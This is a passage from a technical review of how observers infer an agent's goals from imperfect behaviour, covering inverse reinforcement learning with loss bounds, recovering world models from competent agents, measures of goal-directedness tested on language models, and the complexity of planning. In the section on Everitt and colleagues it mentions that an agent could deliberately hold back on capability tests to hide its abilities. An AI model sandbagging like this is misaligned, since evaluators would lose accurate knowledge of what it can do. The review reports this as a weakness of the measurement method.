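Kim and colleagues give two guarantees about how close the remaining rewards come to the right ones. They measure the error by asking how much the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. If some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally and has a small bound, the error is at most

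‖d − d∗‖₁ + ε

The first term adds up the differences between how that demonstrator and the optimal policy spend their time. This guarantee isn't very surprising, since it requires behaviour that is already close to optimal.

Their other guarantee covers cases like the two couriers, where nobody is close to optimal. It requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator can rule it out. That demonstrator's loss under a correct reward must be close to its declared bound, and the wrong reward must widen the gap between the demonstrator and the optimal policy. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward would then exceed the bound, which rules that reward out. A finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough, but the observer can't check this condition directly, because it refers to the optimal policy.

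A constant reward satisfies every bound, so Kim and colleagues choose from the feasible set the reward that most clearly separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy believed to be much worse. Like Ng and Russell's preference for the widest separation, this adds a criterion that doesn't follow from the demonstrators' behaviour.

### How rival methods fail

Likelihood-based methods add up the evidence from all demonstrators, so several careless ones can outweigh a careful one. Loss bounds instead rule out a goal if any one demonstrator's average loss under it would exceed their bound. Suppose parcels are for the blue door on the right, the red door is on the left, and a wrong turn loses 2. A careful courier with a bound of 0.2 turns right nine times in ten, while four careless couriers, each with a bound of 2, always turn left. The careless couriers' bound can't rule out either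 door, but the careful courier would lose 1.8 on average if the parcels were for the red door, so only blue remains. A Boltzmann observer that sets β to 1 for the careful courier and 0.25 for the careless ones would favour red by about 55 to 1 after ten deliveries each.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this failure for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). However small their first guarantee makes the error, they can add enough bad demonstrators to make the maximum entropy method's error large. The construction puts the maximum entropy method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because demonstrators who always choose the worse action do not err at random, as the method assumes, while the loss bounds are correct by assumption. But habitual errors are common, and misjudging them makes the method much less accurate here.

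They find a similar failure in methods that learn from rankings. In their example, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two mostly take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The observer learns only that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the last. The ranking method then assigns all the reward to the second-best action, because it appears more often in the behaviour of the higher-ranked demonstrators. The feasible set gives the right answer, though this time it is helped by an optimal demonstrator with a bound of zero.

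Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy IRL on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move an agent from one square to another. The table shows how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. A perfect inference scores 0.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Loss bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
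| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Loss bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators who know a single portal are more impressive, because the twentieth demonstrator was no better than the first. Kim and colleagues declared the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so the method succeeded without finely graded bounds. They fixed β at 1 for the maximum entropy method, and fitting it might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

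They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five uses of tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. On average, the model trained with loss bounds scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy, which is worse than guessing. This comparison is less convincing because the loss-bound method was given solutions with every tool replaced by "unknown" as its baseline of bad behaviour. That baseline marked "unknown" as bad, while the maximum entropy method was trained to imitate demonstrators who wrote it most of the time.

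### Where the loss bounds come from

These results all require a bound high enough to keep the correct goal. For the two couriers, any bound from 1 to just under 3 gives the right answer. A bound of 3 or more keeps all four goals, and a bound below 1 eliminates all of them, so the observer at least knows that something is wrong. With a single courier, the observer can't tell that the bound is too low. If the courier turns right by mistake with a parcel for the red door, an observer who allows a loss of 1 concludes that the parcel is for the blue door and has no reason to doubt it.

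When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up on separate data. This is reasonable for teaching a machine a task, because an engineer can see whether the machine performs well. It is much harder when the aim is to learn what a person values, because measuring the person's losses requires knowing the goal that the observer is trying to infer. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by measuring people's losses on assigned goals, but using that method to find the bounds has the same weakness as using it to estimate β.

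Even so, a loss bound is easier to get right than a complete account of someone's errors. The bound only has to be high enough, so an unsure observer can raise it and accept a vaguer answer. Boltzmann rationality has no equally safe value of β, because at any β above zero, a long enough run of the same mistake will lead the observer to infer the wrong goal.

### What competent behaviour reveals about the environment

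Kim and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the environment works and wants to find the goal, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that the observer chooses the goals and wants to learn about the environment. Richens and colleagues' agent accepts instructions and must meet their standard of competence for every goal up to some depth n, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. They prove that, under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover an approximate world model from it.

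The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when someone pushes it:

1. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then push the door 50 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a red button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.
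2. The observer notes which button the agent would press. After that, the agent can't influence how often the door opens, so a competent agent should choose the more likely result. It doesn't have to carry out the rest of the task.
3. The observer repeats the question for different values of k. The agent should press red when k is low and green when k is high.
4. The value of k at which the agent switches, divided by 50, is an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

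If the door opens half the time, an optimal agent switches at k = 25. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch there too, because at k = 24 green has a 44 per cent chance of success and red has 56 per cent, so choosing green would give the agent less than nine-tenths of the better chance. With δ = 0.9, the agent may take the worse bet as long as it is at least a tenth as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch anywhere from 20 to 30. Longer tasks make up for this lack of skill. With 500 pushes, the same agent must switch between 235 and 265, which puts the estimate between 0.47 and 0.53.

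For a transition whose true probability is p, the theorem guarantees an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of 50 pushes has depth 101, and one of 500 pushes has depth 1,001. When p is 0.5, the bound is about 0.07 both for δ = 0.1 at depth 101 and for δ = 0.9 at depth 1,001. But for a rare event with p = 0.001, the bound at δ = 0.1 and depth 101 is nearly 0.005, which is almost five times p. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing about dangers that rarely arise.

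Even a δ of 0.9 requires a highly reliable agent at depth 1,001. If each sub-goal carries an independent risk of a slip that ruins the whole task, the agent must keep that risk below about 0.23 per cent to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate. A δ of 0.1 at depth 101 also requires high reliability, with a limit of about 0.10 per cent. However, the proof needs competence at only a small selection of the goals, so the assumption is less demanding than the theorem's wording suggests.

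Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Suppose an agent presses the left of two switches whenever someone asks it to turn on a lamp. The left switch must be at least as likely to work as the right one, but both might work 1 per cent of the time, or both 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals places no limits on any transition probability. Only goals with several steps make the agent weigh probabilities against each other in a way that reveals their size.

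The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, but the procedure still worked because their average regret was low.

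That is encouraging for real systems, which may be excellent at most tasks and very bad at a few. But each agent in the experiment planned with an explicit model that it had learned from experience. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour. It doesn't show how well the procedure works on agents built without one. The theorem shows that if those agents are competent enough, their policies also contain the information in such a model, even if the agents don't use it to plan.

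Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which recovers only an agent's beliefs about its environment, whether or not they are true. Competence ties the agent's choices to what actually happens, and an observer can test it. The argument also limits where anyone should assume competence, because we have no guarantee that an agent will perform well on long tasks in an environment too complicated for it to learn.

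### Agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment

The original theorem requires an agent that never randomises and always sees the state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. If the agent may choose at random, the new theorem requires δ to be below 0.5. Otherwise the agent could choose between the green and red buttons by coin toss every time and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door. The guarantee is also weaker. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes, the estimate can be off by about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

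Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The original bets group together every sequence in which the door opens at most k times, which is an enormous number. Cifuentes offers a choice between two specific sequences, such as the door opening once or staying shut s times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.2, an optimal agent bets on it staying shut when s is 7 and on it opening when s is 8. From this switch alone, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. The observer therefore needs to assume competence at far fewer goals.

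The result for partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the door as often as the task requires. Only the first choice takes knowledge, and that choice is enough to reveal the probability. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

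The goals also have to refer to what really happens, whether or not the agent can observe it. If they referred only to the agent's observations, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. When goals refer to what really happens, an agent can satisfy the competence assumption by choosing the right button and wandering blindly, without ever finding out that it has achieved its goal.

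## The view that trying should be measured apart from succeeding

A beginner who loses every game of Go is still trying to win. An observer who puts a strict limit on regret would wrongly rule out winning as the beginner's goal, while a limit loose enough to allow that goal would rule out almost no others. Some researchers therefore want to measure how far behaviour is aimed at a goal, regardless of its results. Such a measure has to compare the behaviour with something other than the best possible behaviour, and it is difficult to decide what that should be.

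### Focus

Shimi's proposal in *Focus* is to compare an agent with everything that learning to pursue the goal might produce, including the clumsy early stages. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the goal as a set of states, with a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Train policies on this reward by reinforcement learning, with varying amounts of training, and keep the half-trained policies as well as the finished ones.
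3. Measure the distance between the agent's policy and this collection. If no policy randomises, the distance can be the number of states in which the agent's choice differs from that of the nearest policy.
4. The smaller the distance, the greater the agent's focus on the goal.

Suppose a courier always takes the long way to the red door because it has never discovered the shortcut. A learner that had so far found only the long route would behave in exactly the same way, so the courier's focus on the red door is as high as it can be, despite the extra steps.

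The collection can't include untrained policies. Otherwise any policy would qualify after zero steps of training, and every agent would have perfect focus on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. Joe Collman, a commenter, pointed out that a Go program that had visited every position would already be extremely strong, so this rule would exclude beginners again. Shimi agreed and had no better rule to offer.

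Rohin Shah also objected, in the comments on *Focus*, that a collection covering every possible learning algorithm would include pathological ones, such as "if the goal is G, output this particular policy, and otherwise learn normally". Any policy would then count as focused. Shimi replied that keeping these policies out is the main problem and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong starting point, but still expected that there is some way to compute focus.

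Using only one ordinary algorithm would exclude the pathological ones. Shimi's example was SARSA, which in its simplest form keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each state. But updating one entry doesn't change the others, so the algorithm learns nothing about situations it hasn't met. Shah considers the ability to generalise a key feature of goal-directedness. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A learner that had already updated every state would have learned that the fruit is bitter and would avoid it, so the measure would count this sensible experiment against the person.

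Shimi answered that the person could still have high focus if such mistakes were rare, and that including algorithms that learn a model of their environment might allow some generalisation. The first reply works for someone in familiar surroundings but is less convincing for someone who has just arrived in a new country, where most meals may be unfamiliar.

Focus also tends to be higher for vague goals. An agent's focus on "the red door or the blue door" is always at least as high as its focus on the red door alone, and every agent has maximum focus on the set of all states. Shimi would therefore give less weight to goals that include more states. That doesn't help distinguish two equally narrow goals, as an example from another commenter, Michele Campolo, shows. In a row of 1,000 positions, an agent can either step forward or return to the start. One agent has learned to reach position 50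 and another to reach position 51. Their policies need to differ only at position 50, so each agent has almost perfect focus on the other's goal. Shimi suggested that behaviour may not be enough to tell such goals apart. But watching the agents at position 50 would immediately distinguish them, so the problem seems to be that the distance measure counts every state equally.

Shimi's later post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* breaks focus into several factors. One is how reliably the agent reaches the goal from different starting points and in different environments. Another is efficiency, the number of steps the optimal policy would need divided by the number the agent takes. A courier who takes five steps when three would be enough scores 0.6. These factors are easier to define than a collection of half-trained policies, but they make success part of the measure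 again, so the courier who never found the shortcut gets a lower score.

### Explaining failure by the agent's limits

A wasp flies into a trap baited with sugar water and can't get out. Morgan Rogers points out in *Goal-directedness* that "the wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts this behaviour better than "the wasp wants sugar". Similarly, if a weak chess program loses most of its games, "it is trying to lose" may score higher as an explanation than "it is trying to win".

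Rogers's remedy is to include the agent's limits in the explanation. For example, the wasp wants to bring food back to the nest, but it overestimates its chances of leaving the trap. A full explanation has four parts: how the agent thinks the world works, what its goal is, what it knows about its current situation, and how well it reasons. Each part starts from a simple default, which for the agent's beliefs and reasoning is perfect rationality. Any departure from a default makes the explanation more complex, so it is worth including only if it improves the predictions enough.

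For example, an animal avoids all berries, although the sweet ones are the best food available. If a sweet berry is worth 2, a poisonous one is worth −100, and one in fifty is poisonous, the average berry is worth −0.04. The animal's behaviour is therefore sensible if we include in the explanation that it can't tell the berries apart.

Limitations can explain too much. Shah's recipe makes any behaviour optimal for some invented, complicated goal, and Rogers conjectures that a complicated enough version of any one of the four parts could do the same while the other three stay simple. Stuart Armstrong has already given an argument for the case of reasoning. An agent that always picks the worst action for a goal behaves exactly like one that always picks the best action for the opposite goal, and the two explanations are about equally complex. Rogers concludes that an observer has to compare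 whole classes of explanations at similar levels of complexity, rather than just find one good explanation and check whether it contains a goal. Rogers leaves open how to turn that comparison into a number.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues do arrive at a number, by asking how much better we can predict an agent if we assume it has a certain goal. They avoid assuming that the agent is good at pursuing the goal by considering every level of performance it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that performs exactly that well. In a Markov decision process, these are the policies of the maximum entropy model, with the rationality parameter β free to take any value. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the accuracy of whichever of these policies predicts the agent best, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

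MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, π_β is the model's, n is the number of actions available, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions.

In their smallest example, a mouse stands between two ends of a corridor. It can see which end has the cheese, and it makes one move. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model fits best when it also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an average log-probability of

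0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because β can be negative. This is reasonable for measuring whether the mouse's behaviour has anything to do with the cheese. To measure whether the mouse wants the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance.

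Changing the units of reward doesn't affect MEG, because the best-fitting β changes to compensate. But scores for tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable, because an agent that makes more decisions can provide more evidence of its goal. MEG measures the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that the agent has the goal rather than acting at random. Ten runs of the 80 per cent mouse typically favour the goal by about 7 to 1.

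When the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG is the highest score for any goal in a chosen class. The highest-scoring goal can be narrower than the agent's true goal. In the grid-world experiment with the enlarged target area, the optimal policies' scores for their true goal fell, but their highest score for any goal stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained their behaviour better than the true goal.

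The class of goals must also exclude the agent's own actions, or Shah's recipe would give the maximum score to any policy that never randomises. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. But if the observer leaves what the agent cares about out of the class, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the agent has none.

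MEG allows for failure but doesn't distinguish between its causes. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that always follows its nose and a mouse with an excellent sense of smell that often doesn't bother to may both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Both then have a MEG of 0.19, although the first is doing everything it can.

### Performance compared with ability

Zhi-Xuan made a related distinction in a reply to *Focus*. In a model such as SIPS, an agent can fail because it searches badly or because it stops searching early, and these roughly correspond to a lack of competence and a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues turned effort into a measure for language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

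GD = (agent's return − random return) / (ceiling − random return)

All three returns are averages. The ceiling is the best return achievable with the agent's capabilities. Suppose random play scores 20, the agent scores 50, its ceiling is 60 and the true optimum is 100. The agent gets 30 of the 40 points available to it above random play, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. Measured against the optimum, it would be only 30/80, or 0.375, and the difference would be due to the agent's limited capabilities rather than a lack of trying.

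To estimate the ceiling, Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test the agent on each part separately. Their tasks involve three to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
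- Plan and execute: do the same, but also build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- Combined: build the two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

In the first task, the agent can measure a block any number of times. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, but the average of 16 readings is typically off by only 0.2. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The model's ceiling is the average height of the simulated agent's towers over 10,000 simulations.

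The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to their ceilings, but most models fell clearly short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

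Goal-directedness scores did not simply follow performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

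One alternative explanation is that language models get worse as their working text gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the three Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the main cause, although it did affect Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, though even with encouragement it remained far below its ceiling. This suggests that effort explains part of the shortfall, since encouragement is unlikely to improve a model's ability to measure blocks.

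The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also watched how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. The results matched the ranking except for the Gemini models, but those were three of the eight, so the tower test supports the claim only weakly.

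The method depends on agents trying hard at the separate parts. If the agent in the numerical example also holds back there, its ceiling might appear to be 50 instead of 60, and it would get a perfect goal-directedness score of 1. An agent with a reason to hide its abilities could do this deliberately. Conversely, a model that can do every part but doesn't see how to combine them will score too low, although Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach.

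A low score also indicates a lack of effort only toward the goal in the instructions. Developers may train models to keep their answers short, and a model that measures each block once could be pursuing that goal very well. The models tested are now old, and the reasoning models that Everitt and colleagues tried often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to test systematically. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can fail to use its full ability than evidence of how hard current models try.

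People seem to make a similar allowance when they watch each other. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that people judge an action by how efficiently that agent usually moves. In their first experiment, participants quickly learned an agent's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when working out the agent's goal. In the second, participants explained what they saw in their own words, and whether they gave an unnecessary movement a purpose depended on how efficient it was for that agent, not on the path's objective efficiency.

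When a courier weaves towards the blue door, we would expect observers to ignore the weaving if the courier always weaves, but they may look for a reason if the courier normally walks straight. This baseline reflects what the agent usually does, whereas Everitt and colleagues' ceiling reflects what it can do. An observer who discounts habits could therefore miss a goal that the agent always pursues, such as checking every noticeboard along the way.

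### Whether goal-directedness has an objective measure

Each of these measures depends on the observer's choices, such as which goals to consider or how to divide a task into parts. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this is unavoidable. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

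Rajcic and Søgaard begin with some awkward cases for MEG. If the corridor contains no cheese, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so every way of behaving scores 0. They object that 0 is then the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because a score of 0 correctly indicates that the mouse's movements are no evidence either way. They think such technical problems would be easy to fix, and suggest that comparing an agent with its own capabilities might help with another case, a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. But Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no answer for the stone, because its ceiling equals its random return and the ratio is 0/0.

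Their more serious objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not tomorrow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Adding a condition to any goal produces a new goal, and the agent's behaviour so far may fit both equally well.

Other agents make it even harder to tell what an agent is trying to do. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to reason about what the second believes about the first, and so on. Including this reasoning quickly makes a model too large to compute, but without it the model may be wrong about what both mice are trying to do.

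Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the question. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

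That experiment is not strong evidence that goals are undetectable. The classifier saw only the networks' raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that its failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used. Researchers more often examine activations, the signals inside a network as it runs. Xu and Rivera did so in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, using versions of the language model Llama 2 trained on maths problems. Some versions received feedback on every word fragment in a solution, and others on only one or ten. A classifier trained on one set of problems could also tell apart the versions trained on another set. But it detected how often a model had received feedback, which Rajcic and Søgaard could fairly say is not the same as having a goal.

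Defenders of measurement can also accept that every score is relative to a model but deny that this makes the score arbitrary. A mountain's height depends on where we put zero, but it has a right answer once we agree to measure from sea level. Likewise, two observers who agree on the goal, the environment and the set of possible actions will calculate the same MEG for the same policy. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a version of this reply. They don't reject the measures as practical tools, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

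Experiments can partly solve the problem of describing goals finely enough. An observer who wonders whether the mouse wants cheese or just something yellow can put a yellow sponge in the corridor. No series of tests will exclude every alternative, but many of the remaining differences, such as whether the mouse would accept mozzarella, won't matter to someone who only wants to keep it out of the larder.

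Arghal and colleagues combined experiments of this kind with an examination of the model's internals. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, could see each whole maze. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern from an agent that is trying to reach the goal but has limited ability. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model was distracted or had a weak second goal of collecting keys.

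The researchers also trained probes, which are classifiers that predict facts about the maze from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks like a mistake on the true map may therefore be sensible on the model's own map. This is close to what Rogers proposed, but here the observer has evidence of the agent's mistaken beliefs and doesn't have to invent them to fit its behaviour. It doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because the researchers gave the model its goal and knew what to look for. Finding an unknown goal this way would be much harder.

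## Whether optimal behaviour can be computed, and whether that matters

Several of the assumptions described so far compare an agent with the best possible policy, which is useful only if someone can work out what that policy achieves. For small problems this is easy. If we can list every state of a Markov decision process (MDP), we can find the optimal value of each state by linear programming, which means minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

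minimise Σₛ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

Kim and colleagues use the same inequalities, and the minimisation lowers each V(s) to exactly the best expected return from s. The courier's ring has eight positions and two directions, so there are 8 unknowns and 16 inequalities.

Linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that many processors working in parallel probably can't solve them dramatically faster.

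In older polynomial-time methods for linear programming, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* With OpenAI's algorithm from November 2026, the number of operations no longer depends on how many decimal places the rewards and probabilities have. But the linear program still needs an inequality for every action in every state.

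### Too many states to list

Suppose a robot moves around a 20-by-20 grid that contains 15 items, each of which is on or off. A state consists of the robot's position and the setting of every item, so there are 400 × 2¹⁵ states, or about 13 million. A laptop can store a value for each of them. With 50 items, there are about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ states, and a computer that updated a billion values per second would take 14 years to update every state's value once.

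The description of the problem has hardly grown, because each item adds only a line or two, such as "the switch in square 12 turns on item 7 if item 3 is off". Complexity theory measures difficulty against the length of the description, and sorts problems into classes:

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find.
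- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for a description of length n.
- NEXP is like NP, but allows exponential time for checking a solution.

Each class includes all those above it. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it.

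*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group can be checked quickly by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

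The table shows how computationally hard various planning problems are. Each problem is to decide whether some policy achieves at least a given expected return or, for chess and Go, whether a player can force a win.

| Problem | Difficulty | Is it certainly intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| States listed and visible | P-complete | No, it is tractable |
| Compact description, few steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
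| Compact description, as many steps as there are states | EXP-complete | Yes |
| States listed but partly hidden, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Team whose members see different things | NEXP-complete | Yes |
| Chess and Go on boards of any size | EXP-complete | Yes |
| States partly hidden, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | Yes, no program can always answer |

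The "yes" entries for EXP and NEXP are certain because mathematicians have proved that both classes contain problems outside P. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* states that, in planning, no polynomial-time method can compute the optimal policy if the problem's description is compact enough.

Hidden states make planning harder because the agent has to act on everything it has seen so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps, and a policy may need a different action for each. If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, a result that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits to Madani and colleagues. If future rewards are discounted, a program can get as close as we like to the best value, because distant rewards add very little, but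 it can't always decide whether some policy reaches a given value exactly. If the aim is to maximise the chance of ever reaching a goal, even a rough estimate of the best chance is impossible in general.

Optimal behaviour is even harder to compute for teams. Suppose two couriers share a delivery round but can't talk, and each sees only one corridor. The best action for one courier depends on what the other will do after observations the first never sees. This planning problem is NEXP-complete even if the team acts for fewer steps than there are states.

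The results for chess and Go concern versions of the games played on boards of any size, because complexity theory studies how difficulty grows as a problem gets larger. They also assume rules that let games go on for a very long time. Ordinary chess is a single finite problem, so in principle a table could list the best move in every position. But chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that examined a billion billion per second would need more than 10¹⁹ years to examine them all.

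AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, is an extreme case. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer can run it, partly because that would require knowing which programs ever produce an answer. Hutter also described a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action, or about 10³⁰ × t even when l is only 100.

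### Results that rest on conjectures

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that we have no good approaches to it. The PSPACE results in the table depend on P ≠ PSPACE, which is a slightly safer assumption than P ≠ NP. Planning with hidden states might be intractable even if P = NP, and a proof that P ≠ NP would show that it is.

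A recent refutation shows why it matters whether a result is proved or conditional. Suppose there are n switches and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on, switch 17 is off, or switch 40 is on". Deciding whether some setting satisfies every rule is an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. The exponential time hypothesis held that every method for solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Fortnow, 2016) listed a stronger version of this hypothesis among several assumptions that computer scientists would probably not disprove soon. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the original hypothesis is false, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler proof a month later.

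Many published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis and are now unsupported, though they could still be true, as Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm gives no faster way to find the shortest tour of n places, for which the best exact methods still take about 2ⁿ steps. It also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that it tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The results in the table don't rely on the hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

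### The agent's burden and the observer's

Inferring an agent's goal can take more computation than pursuing it, because the observer may have to plan for every goal the agent might have, while the agent plans only for its own goal and only from the situations it meets. Suppose the robot with 15 items is trying to produce one of the 32,768 possible patterns of on and off. Each pattern needs its own table of 13 million values, or about 4 × 10¹¹ values in all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this computation "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems, and they designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search to avoid it by planning only as far ahead as the agent does. Even then, computing the exact probability of each goal is intractable, so they estimate it from a sample of plans.

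An observer can sometimes check whether a policy is optimal with less work than the agent needs to find an optimal one. Ng and Russell's condition allows this when the observer has the complete policy and can list all the states.

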